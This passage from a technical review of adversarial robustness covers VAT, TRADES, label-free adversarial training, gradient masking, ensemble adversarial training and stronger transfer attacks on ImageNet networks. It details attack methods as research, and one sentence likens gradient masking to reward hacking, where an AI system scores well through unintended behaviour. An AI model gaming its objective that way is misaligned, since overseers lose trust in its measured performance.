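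VAT later lost its lead in learning from few labels. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, attributed its main limitation to confining perturbations to a ball of radius ε. Two images of the same class that are more than 2ε apart can still receive different labels, and increasing ε to connect them may move some images into another class. They replaced the additive perturbation with worst-case versions of changes that normally preserve the class, such as small shifts, distortions and colour changes. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, their method outperformed VAT and the other regularisation methods they tested.

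### Why these results are not evidence of a defence

VAT and adversarial training both use an inner attack. In adversarial training the attack uses the correct label to search for errors, while in VAT it uses no label and searches for the small change to the image that most alters the model's predictions. VAT's eigenvector method relies on the L2 ball, while most defences use the L-infinity norm. VAT requires about as much computation as single-step adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and far less than training with a ten-step inner attack, which needs ten gradient calculations before each weight update.

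The direction that VAT finds can point away from an error. The approximation ½ rᵀHr has the same value for r and −r, so the random start determines which one the attack returns. One may lower the probability of the predicted class while the other raises it. This hardly matters for smoothing a prediction, but an attacker who wants a wrong label needs the perturbation that lowers that probability.

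The perturbations that gave the best accuracy were also much larger than those normally considered for a defence. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues described the images at the best ε as "on the verge of total corruption". They tested the robustness of networks trained with and without VAT, using virtual adversarial examples of increasing size. The VAT network made far fewer errors on perturbations small enough to leave the image recognisable, including perturbations computed on the other network. But VAT uses this same attack in training, and the evidence in both papers is about generalisation to new clean images, with no results for accuracy under PGD or another strong multi-step attack.

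### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned a similar penalty into a defence. They started by dividing a classifier's robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within distance ε of the decision boundary. One of their networks had 84.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.61% accuracy under PGD. Its natural error was 15.08% and its boundary error at least 28.31%, so most of its errors under attack were on images it classified correctly when clean.

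The two parts can conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between adjacent intervals of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each. Real images need not behave like this, but the example shows that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can differ.

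Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(·|x, θ) ‖ p(·|x′, θ) ) ]

The first term penalises wrong labels on the clean image, and the second penalises changes in the prediction within the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues weighted the second term by 1/λ and allowed losses other than the KL divergence; later papers usually call the weight β and use the KL divergence. TRADES is close to ordinary training when β is near zero, and a very large β favours a classifier that gives every image the same prediction.

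The second term of the TRADES loss has VAT's form, with two changes that matter for defence. TRADES uses an L-infinity budget in its CIFAR-10 experiments and solves the inner problem with ten steps of PGD during training. As in VAT, the gradient of the inner objective is zero at the clean image, so the attack begins by adding a little random noise.

### The TRADES bound

The theory behind TRADES covers classifiers with two classes. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let f(x) be the classifier's score, and let the sign of f(x) be its prediction. Let φ be a loss such as the logistic loss, which is small when yf(x) is large and positive. For losses that meet a standard condition, Zhang and colleagues proved that

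R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ]

R_rob is the robust error, and R*_nat is the lowest natural error that any classifier could achieve. R_φ is the average loss on clean data, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ, which depends on φ, converts excess loss into excess error. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, ψ is the identity function.

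Each term on the right bounds one part of the robust error. An earlier theorem shows that the first term bounds the excess natural error. If a decision boundary lies within ε of x, some x′ in the budget has a score that is zero or opposite in sign to f(x), so f(x)f(x′) is at most zero and φ is at least 1 there. The second term, which averages the maximum of φ over all images, is therefore at least the share of images near a boundary.

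A second theorem shows that the two sides are almost equal for some data and some classifier, so no tighter bound of this kind could hold in every case. On a task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 3, Zhang and colleagues estimated the gap at about 0.006, using PGD to approximate the worst perturbations.

The bound does not certify a network trained with TRADES, because it requires the true maximum over x′, which PGD may miss. The version for more than two classes also replaces φ with cross-entropy and omits ψ⁻¹, changes that the paper presents as heuristics. The theorem gives a reason to penalise the difference between two predictions, which VAT had done without a guarantee about robust error.

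### What β does, and how the results held up

For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

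With β = 6 and a larger network, TRADES reached the 56.61% given above, and 1,000 steps of PGD lowered it only to 56.43%. Mądry and colleagues' released network had 47.04% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. TRADES also won the defence track of a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the labels a network returned. The mean L2 perturbation needed to fool the winning entry was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

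TRADES did outperform ordinary adversarial training, but by less than those CIFAR-10 figures imply. Uesato and colleagues retrained the method of Mądry and colleagues using the same network depth and shorter training schedule as TRADES, and obtained 52.93% accuracy under a 20-step attack. They also tested both networks with the stronger MultiTargeted attack, which runs a separate search towards every wrong class, each with 200 steps and 20 random restarts. TRADES fell to 52.58% and the retrained network to 47.10%. TRADES's lead shrank from more than nine points to about five and a half, and its own accuracy was four points lower than under the earlier, weaker test.

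Some training runs fail more seriously. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3 and different random seeds. One network had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. A gradient-free attack reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, well below its PGD result, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

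With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, the problem appeared in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made it more common. In the failing run that Li and colleagues examined closely, the network was at times more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones, as Kurakin and colleagues had seen with label leaking. Li and colleagues think the cause here is different. In their view, the attack pushes two predictions apart while training pulls them together, and the network can lower the loss by becoming hard for gradient attacks to search. Some runs recovered on their own. For the others, Li and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the images whenever a measure of the attack's convergence passes a threshold.

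### Adversarial training without labels

The second term in TRADES contains no label, so it also works on unlabelled images. Uesato and colleagues based their method, unsupervised adversarial training, on this fact. They argued that most of the difficulty lies in smoothness, because the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 46% under attack. A modest number of labels may be enough for the network to learn the classes, and training on unlabelled images can then help keep its predictions stable.

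"Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?" (2019) tested two versions of unsupervised adversarial training. The first, with online targets, penalises the KL divergence between the predictions on the clean and attacked image, as VAT does, but finds the perturbation with ten steps of PGD. The attack treats the predicted class as the correct label and tries to cause an error. Maximising the divergence directly could fail, because a random start might happen to raise the probability of the predicted class, and the gradient would then keep raising it. The second version, with fixed targets, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses its predictions to label the rest, and runs standard adversarial training on the combined set. Using both versions together worked best.

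On CIFAR-10, the combined method used 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images and reached 54.1% accuracy under a 20-step attack at ε = 8/255. Training on the labelled images alone gave 32.5%, and training with correct labels for all 36,000 gave 55.5%. On SVHN at ε = 0.01, with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images, the corresponding accuracies were 84.4% for the combined method, 66.0% for the labelled images alone and 86.2% with correct labels for every image. All of these accuracies would probably be lower under the MultiTargeted attack, but the comparison suggests that labelling the additional images would have added less than two points.

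When Uesato and colleagues gave half of the additional images a random incorrect label, robust accuracy fell surprisingly little, by less than ten percentage points. Training on an image with a wrong label can still make the network's prediction more stable under small changes to that image.

Uesato and colleagues also proved a result for an idealised problem with two classes, in which the inputs form a Gaussian cloud around each of two opposite points. Earlier work had shown that one labelled example can be enough to classify these inputs accurately, but that robust classification needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension. Uesato and colleagues showed that the additional examples need no labels. Their procedure uses the single labelled example to guess the labels of the others, then averages all of them to estimate the direction that separates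 the classes. Few of the guesses are wrong, because one example already gives an accurate classifier.

Other versions use a separate network's predictions on clean images as targets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines this with TRADES by penalising the divergence between the robust network's prediction on an attacked unlabelled image and an ordinary network's prediction on the clean version. Unlabelled images from the web can raise robust accuracy further.

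The same CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments included a version of VAT, which gives some indication of how it performs under a multi-step attack. Uesato and colleagues adapted it to the L-infinity norm by replacing the power iteration with one FGSM step of size ε. With the full set of unlabelled images, it was more robust than the methods that used only labelled data, but less robust than the online-target version, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on SVHN. The two methods differed mainly in the inner attack, which took one step in VAT and ten in the online-target version, so a search good enough to improve clean accuracy still left room for more robustness.

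## Gradient masking and ensemble adversarial training, 2017–2018

The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained made more errors on single-step attacks computed from other networks' gradients than on those computed from its own. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues traced this odd result to gradient masking, in which the network's gradients no longer led to the adversarial examples nearby. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the training attacks on other networks, whose gradients stay fixed. Networks trained this way resisted the transfer attacks of 2017 well, but stronger transfer attacks defeated them within two years.

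### Two ways to lower the training loss

Single-step training replaces the maximum in the min-max objective with the loss at a single point, the image x_FGSM that the attack returns:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

For a network flexible enough to fit almost any function, robustness and gradient masking both minimise this:

- With robustness, the loss at x_FGSM and the true maximum are both close to zero: L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0.
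- With gradient masking, the loss at x_FGSM is far below the true maximum: L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Tramèr and colleagues call the masked solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

A one-dimensional example shows how a single step can fail. Suppose the attacker can change one number by δ, anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is

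L(δ) = 1 + sin(πδ)

At δ = 0 the loss is 1 and its slope is π, so a linear approximation predicts a loss of about 4.14 after a full step to δ = 1. The actual loss there is 1, the same as on the unaltered input, because the attack has stepped over the maximum of 2 at δ = 0.5. Training on δ = 1 doesn't penalize the network for the higher loss at δ = 0.5.

An attack can avoid this by starting somewhere else. If it first moves to δ = −0.25, the slope is still positive, and a step using the remaining 0.75 of the budget lands on the peak. A first move to +0.25 leads to δ = 1 again, so an attacker who picks the direction at random succeeds half the time. Small steps also work. Two steps of 0.25 from zero reach the peak, where the slope is zero and the search stops.

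This argument proves only that the degenerate minimum exists. Whether training ends up there is an empirical question.

### Signs of masking in trained networks

Tramèr and colleagues examined Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 network and trained a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way. Both networks were trained on adversarial examples from Step-LL, a single-step attack towards the least likely class. Step-LL doesn't use the correct label, so label leaking could not explain the networks' apparent robustness.

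For 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after Step-LL with the highest loss that an iterative attack could find. Step-LL reached an average of 19% of that loss on an Inception v3 with ordinary training, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, the figures were 17% and 8%. The paper says Step-LL gets "within 19%" of the optimum, which would normally mean at least 81% of it, but they interpret the drop to 7% as a sign of a weaker attack, so the figures must be shares of the optimum. The true shares are lower if the iterative attack missed the maximum.

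The gradient also pointed in a less useful direction after adversarial training. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found sharp curvature very close to the image, so the slope at the image itself gave little information about the loss further away. Masking can also happen when the loss is so flat that the gradient almost vanishes, as Biggio and colleagues had found in their PDF detectors, but here the average size of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Wiyatno and colleagues list other sources of masking, such as random operations and operations with no usable derivative, but those are usually part of a defence's design, whereas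 the masking here was a by-product of training.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared several attacks on the ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified. All the attacks used ε = 16/256.

| Network and training | Clean | Step-LL, own gradients | Step-LL, best transfer | Step-LL after a random step | Two-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
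| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, with Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, with Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

As expected, the attack did more harm to both ordinary networks when it used their own gradients than when it used another network's. After adversarial training, another network's gradients did more harm for both architectures.

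Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained networks were also weaker against ordinary networks. Step-LL images from the ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2% error in an ordinary Inception v4, while those from the adversarially trained version caused 31.1%. If training had only made the network resistant to this kind of perturbation, the images should have remained as effective against other networks. The weaker transfer is good evidence that training had caused the attack to produce weaker perturbations.

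### A random first step

The attack in the table's fifth column is R+Step-LL, a variant of R+FGSM, which Tramèr and colleagues designed to get away from the sharp curvature near the image before computing a gradient. R+FGSM spends part α of the budget on a random move and the rest on a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), where z is random Gaussian noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)), with the gradient taken at x′

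R+Step-LL steps towards the least likely class instead. Either attack needs one gradient calculation, the same as FGSM.

Tramèr and colleagues set the random step to α = ε/2, so the attack moves each colour value up or down at random by half the budget, then by the other half in the direction of the gradient's sign. About half the values end up a full ε from where they began, and the rest return to their original value. On a linear classifier, the expected change in score would therefore be half what FGSM achieves. Yet the randomised attack caused more errors than FGSM on every ImageNet network they tested, including those with ordinary training, so some of the curvature near images must exist even without adversarial training.

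The difference was far larger for the adversarially trained Inception v3, where the random step raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The attack with the random step also caused more errors than a two-step attack that followed the gradient both times. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, however, the two-step gradient attack remained slightly stronger.

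The random step makes an attack transfer less well. R+Step-LL images from an ordinary Inception v4 caused 31.4% error in the trained Inception v3, compared with 36.3% for plain Step-LL. The random step therefore helps only an attacker who has access to the target's weights.

R+FGSM exposes the failure of single-step training, so Tramèr and colleagues tried training a network on it, using MNIST. The network classified more than 90% of digits correctly under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. In notes added to the paper in April 2020, they acknowledge that Wong and colleagues had since trained robust networks with a very similar attack by tuning the step sizes and stopping early.

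### A control on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the tests on MNIST with several small architectures and FGSM at ε = 0.3. To rule out label leaking, they used the network's predicted label in the training attack. One architecture barely showed the problem. After adversarial training, it had 11.6% error under FGSM, 11.1% under R+FGSM and at most 8.9% under transferred attacks, so attacks using its own gradients were again more effective than transferred ones.

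The first layer of this architecture was input dropout, which blanks out a random part of the input during training. When Tramèr and colleagues removed that layer and changed nothing else, error under FGSM fell to 4.3% and error under R+FGSM rose to 40.6%. The change would have looked like an improvement if they had tested only with FGSM. They think the random blanking varies the perturbations the network sees, which makes it harder for the network to learn to defeat a single predictable step. But adding input dropout to the other architectures helped only a little, and earlier work had found that it substantially reduces accuracy on ImageNet.

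Robustness on MNIST is also unusually easy to achieve. More than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly black or white, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip at most about 6% of the pixels in the rounded image. Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding to a network with no adversarial training, and its error under a white-box iterative attack was at most 11.4%. They knew of no comparably simple step for photographs, which is one reason that success on MNIST is weak evidence of success on ImageNet.

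### How ensemble adversarial training works

One way to avoid the degenerate minimum is to use a stronger inner attack, at a much higher cost in computation. Tramèr and colleagues instead took the attack partly out of the network's control. They first obtained a few pre-trained networks and froze their weights. For each training batch, the method then

1. picks a source at random, either the network in training or one of the frozen networks;
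2. attacks half the images with Step-LL, using the gradients of that source;
3. updates the weights of the network in training on the mixture of clean and attacked images.

Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so examples generated on a frozen network reasonably approximate the inner maximum. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

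Ensemble adversarial training produces a single network, since the frozen networks are used only during training. A defence that averages the predictions of several networks is a different method, despite the similar name.

Each batch can take less computation than in ordinary single-step training, because the frozen networks never change and their gradients for the whole training set can be computed once in advance. With two frozen networks, only about one batch in three needs a fresh attack. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, which forced them to reduce the batch on each of their 50 machines from 32 images to 16. Training also took longer to converge, with Inception v3 needing about 280 passes through ImageNet, compared with 187 for Kurakin and colleagues' network. They attributed the slower convergence to the smaller batches and the harder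 examples.

### What the theorem promises

Tramèr and colleagues also related their method to domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from some sources of data and then face another. Here each frozen network provides one source, 𝒜ᵢ, which consists of images attacked through that network. The target, 𝒜*, consists of images from an attacker who appears after training. For N training images from k sources, and with probability at least 1 − p, every network h in the class ℋ satisfies

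| R̂(h, 𝒜_train) − R(h, 𝒜*) | ≤ disc(𝒜_train, 𝒜*) + 2R_N(ℋ) + O( √(ln(1/p) / N) )

R̂ is the average loss on the training attacks, and R is the expected loss on the future attack. R_N(ℋ), the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily networks in the class can fit random labels. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, and so does the last term. The discrepancy does not:

disc(𝒜_train, 𝒜*) = (1/k) Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ in ℋ of | P(h₁ = h₂ on 𝒜ᵢ) − P(h₁ = h₂ on 𝒜*) |

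The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of networks, between how often the two agree on images from a training attack and how often they agree on images from the future attack. Suppose two networks agree on 95% of images under each training attack but on only 40% under the future one. The discrepancy is then at least 0.55, and a network with 5% error in training could have 60% error or more under the future attack without contradicting the theorem.

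The guarantee therefore covers only future attacks that resemble the training attacks. Tramèr and colleagues put this informally: the new attacker must not be "much stronger" on average than the frozen ones. Nobody can check this condition before the attack exists. The discrepancy also ranges over every pair of networks in the class, including pairs that no training run would produce. For a class as flexible as deep networks, the discrepancy is probably close to 1, which would make the bound numerically useless. The theorem helps explain why the method might generalise, but the evidence for the method is experimental.

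### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues applied ensemble adversarial training to three ImageNet networks. The first, an Inception v3, had two frozen source models, another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet. The second, also an Inception v3, had those two and an Inception ResNet v2. The third, an Inception ResNet v2, had an Inception v3 and an ordinarily trained Inception ResNet v2.

For the test, they computed attacks on an Inception v4 and two ResNets, none of which had been used in training. They ran five attacks, some single-step and some iterative, on each network and on all three together, for a total of 20. The last column gives the error under the most damaging attack, again at ε = 16/256.

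| Network and training | Clean | Step-LL, own gradients | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, with Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two frozen sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three frozen sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, with Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
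| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble adversarial training lowered the worst transfer error by about 7 percentage points for both architectures compared with single-step training. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 2.2 points for Inception v3 and 0.4 points for Inception ResNet v2. The best network misclassified 27.0% of images under the worst of the 20 attacks, only 7.4 points more than an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 did on clean images.

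Adding a third frozen source lowered the worst transfer error by only 0.6 points. It also raised the error under white-box Step-LL by more than 13 points, because the network was trained on attacks from its own gradients in a quarter of the batches instead of a third. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the network during training, and little from the variety of sources.

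Ensemble adversarial training weakened gradient masking but did not eliminate it. Step-LL reached 13% and 18% of the optimum loss on the two Inception v3 networks, compared with 7% after single-step training and 19% after ordinary training. A two-step attack now did more damage than R+Step-LL, so a first step along the gradient was again better than a random one. When trained with two frozen source models, both architectures still had slightly more error under the worst transfer attack than under Step-LL with their own gradients.

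The MNIST results were less consistent. With three frozen sources, the worst transfer error fell from 10.8% to 6.5% for one architecture and from 29.3% to 14.5% for another. For a fully connected network, it fell only from 32.5% to 29.8% with three sources and rose to 38.6% with one.

### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues estimated how much of the space around an image is adversarial by looking for many perturbations of that image that were perpendicular to one another and all fooled the network. Error rates do not measure this.

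There is a limit to how well such perturbations can follow the gradient. Suppose k perpendicular perturbations each change every colour value by exactly ε. If they all follow the gradient's sign equally well, none can follow it better than 1/√k as well as FGSM does. Tramèr and colleagues proved this limit and found a construction that reaches it, using grids of +1 and −1 known as regular Hadamard matrices. The one for k = 4 has these rows:

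(+, +, +, −), (+, +, −, +), (+, −, +, +), (−, +, +, +)

Any two rows agree in two places and differ in two, so they are perpendicular. Each perturbation repeats one row across the image, following the gradient's sign where the row has a plus and opposing it where the row has a minus. It follows the sign on three quarters of the colour values and opposes it on one quarter, so in a linear model it has half the effect of FGSM. With k = 100, each perturbation follows the sign on 55% of the values and has a tenth of the effect.

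They tested up to 100 directions on each of 500 correctly classified images. For the ordinary Inception v3, 30% of the images had more than 50 adversarial directions. For the network with single-step training, at ε of 10 or more brightness steps, about 80% of the images had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient, as masking would predict, but most of the others had at least 90. With ensemble adversarial training, only a small fraction of images had many adversarial directions. The search relies on the network's gradient, so finding no adversarial directions for a masked network does not show that an image is safe.

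### Two networks that attack each other

In ensemble adversarial training, the source networks are frozen, so they produce the same kinds of attack throughout training. *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (Liao, 2018) instead trains two networks together, each on clean images and on adversarial examples computed from the other, so the source of the attacks changes during training. If one network were frozen, this would be ensemble adversarial training without attacks computed from the trained network's own gradients.

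Liao used R+Step-LL on Adience, a dataset of 26,580 photographs of faces in eight age groups. This training raised VGG16's accuracy on faces attacked through its partner network, a ResNet, from 35.4% to 52.4%, close to its 56.3% on clean images. The ResNet reached 43.3% on attacked faces, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 59.1% to 51.8%.

To check for masking, Liao tested whether adversarial examples from the two networks could still fool an undefended Inception v3. It correctly classified 14.3% of the examples from VGG16, compared with 14.5% before the joint training, and its accuracy on those from the ResNet also fell slightly. The networks had therefore not learned to produce weak attacks, but they gained little white-box robustness. Under R+Step-LL attacks using their own gradients, VGG16 had 7.2% accuracy and the ResNet 12.6%.

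### The NIPS 2017 competition

A competition at NIPS 2017 tested ensemble adversarial training against attacks that its inventors had not chosen. Each attack altered images within a set L-infinity limit, without querying the defences. Each defence then classified the images from all the attacks and was scored on its average accuracy. The organisers chose photographs that were easy to classify, and the Inception ResNet v2 of Tramèr and colleagues classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly.

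That network came first of 70 entries in the opening development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights, which allowed later entrants to attack it with full knowledge. Most of the top defences in the final round still built on it. The final-round winner, which tried to remove the perturbation before classification, also scored 95.3%. The second-place entry randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to the published network, and scored 92.4%.

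An average over many attacks does not show the worst result, and the winning defence was only 11.8% accurate under some attacks. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed the images and then used the published network. It was at least 53.6% accurate against every submitted attack, including those aimed directly at that network. These results are encouraging for ensemble adversarial training, but the randomisation may partly explain them.

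### What the method does not protect against

Ensemble adversarial training gives no useful protection against an attacker who has the weights. Tramèr and colleagues report that under white-box R+Step-LL and iterative attacks, the error was similar to that of the network trained on single-step attacks. They omit the individual figures, but the strongest iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues had reduced that network's accuracy to almost zero. Tramèr and colleagues argued that such attacks matter for a secret network only if they transfer reliably, which they did not in 2017.

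The attacker in these experiments also never queries the target. Such an attacker may know the architecture and the training method, and in the tests even had the same training data. An attacker who can submit images and read the confidence scores could estimate the gradient from how the scores change when the input changes slightly, and then run R+FGSM with the estimate. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out this possibility but did not test it.

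Even for transfer attacks without queries, the results depend on the 20 attacks tested, of which FGSM was the strongest. The iterative attacks transferred poorly, and attacking three networks together was no better than attacking them one at a time. Both weaknesses turned out to be limitations of the attacks available in 2017.

### Stronger transfer attacks

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, improved the transfer of iterative attacks by giving them a memory. Their attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

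gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(gₜ₊₁)

T is the number of steps. The factor μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep, and the best value was about 1, which keeps all of them. Suppose the rescaled gradient for one colour value is +3, −1, +3 and −1 over four steps. An ordinary iterative attack moves that value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the value rises at every step. This makes the attack ignore small local features of the loss, which are likely to be peculiar to the network under attack, and follow trends that other networks may share.

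Momentum alone did not defeat the three networks published by Tramèr and colleagues. At ε = 16 brightness steps, the best attack from a single ordinary network fooled the Inception ResNet v2 on 15.7% of images. Dong and colleagues then held out each published network in turn and attacked six others together by averaging their logits, the raw class scores from which a network computes its probabilities. The resulting images fooled the two Inception v3 networks 37.6% and 40.3% of the time and the Inception ResNet v2 23.3% of the time. Without momentum, the rates were 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%. The six sources included the other two published networks, so the attacker had access to networks closely related to the target. The method won both attack tracks of the NIPS competition.

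Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) developed a more damaging attack that needed only ordinary networks. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, they mapped which parts of a picture most influenced each network's decision. Ordinary networks tended to rely on the same regions, while defended networks relied on different ones. A perturbation that depends too closely on the regions used by its source network is therefore likely to fail against a defended target.

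Their answer was to find one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. For shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. Convolutional networks respond almost identically to an image and a slightly shifted copy, so the gradients are nearly the same apart from the shift. The attack can therefore compute one gradient and blur it with a 15-by-15 filter W:

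x_adv = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇L)

The star denotes convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. This blurring removes fine detail from the perturbation and leaves broad patches. It can be combined with any gradient attack, including one that uses momentum and randomly resizes the image at each step.

The table gives the share of images on which each attack fooled the published networks. Dong and colleagues computed every attack on the same four ordinary networks, with ε = 16 brightness steps and 1,000 images from the competition.

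| Attack | Inception v3, two frozen sources | Inception v3, three frozen sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Momentum, random resizing and blurring | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

FGSM, the strongest attack in the original tests, looks weak in this comparison, although the networks were the same and the budget was nearly the same. The attacker had no weights from any defended network and made no queries, which is the situation ensemble adversarial training was meant to handle. The theorem's condition did not hold because the new attacks were much stronger than those from the frozen networks.

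A third improvement uses skip connections, which carry data around a block of layers unchanged. Each block's output f(z) is added to its input z, so the gradient passing back is multiplied by 1 + f′. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) replaces this factor with 1 + γf′, with γ below 1, so that more of the gradient comes through the skip connections. The reasoning is that this favours low-level features, which transfer better between networks. PGD examples made on a single 152-layer ResNet fooled the published networks on 7–12% of images. The skip-connection change raised this to 20–32%, and adding blurring raised it to 44–53%.

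In their 2020 notes, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the best transfer attack cuts their strongest network's accuracy to 22%. They credit this figure to the skip-connection attack, but it may come from Dong and colleagues, who reported a matching 78.0% success rate in 2019. The single-source attacks in *Skip Connections Matter* fooled that network on at most 44.0% of images.

Ensemble adversarial training still makes transfer attacks harder. In 2017, Dong and colleagues used the momentum attack to generate adversarial images on a 152-layer ResNet. The attack fooled an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 on 44.7% of images and the published ensemble-trained version on 12.9%. But by 2020, researchers had made multi-step adversarial training work on ImageNet, with some robustness even to white-box attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote that it had superseded their ensemble method against both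 white-box and transfer attacks.

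## Training on multi-step attacks, from 2017

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on iterative attacks in 2016 and found that it did not become robust. Mądry and colleagues tried again in 2017 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with projected gradient descent (PGD) as the inner attack. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step white-box attack, while a network with the same architecture trained on FGSM classified none correctly. Most later adversarial training starts from their method, and much of the research since concerns how strong the attack used in training needs to be.

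### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts at a random point within the perturbation budget and repeats a small signed gradient step:

x⁰ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn at random between −ε and ε

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest point within the budget. An L-infinity budget is a box around the image, so the projection clips each colour value to within ε of its original. Without the random start, this is the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues.

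Each step uses the gradient's sign for the same reason as FGSM. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, derive the best step for other norms in the same way. With an L2 limit, this step is α∇L/‖∇L‖₂, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε. Steps proportional to the gradient itself would make little progress, because the gradient at a training image is usually very small.

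The step size and the number of steps together limit how far the attack can move. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, three steps from the original image change a colour value by at most 6/255, so the attack needs a fourth step to reach the edge of the box. From a random start, a value may have to cross the whole box, a distance of 16/255, which takes eight steps. Ten steps cover up to 20/255, so they can reach any corner from any starting point as long as the gradient's signs stay the same. If the signs change, some steps undo earlier ones.

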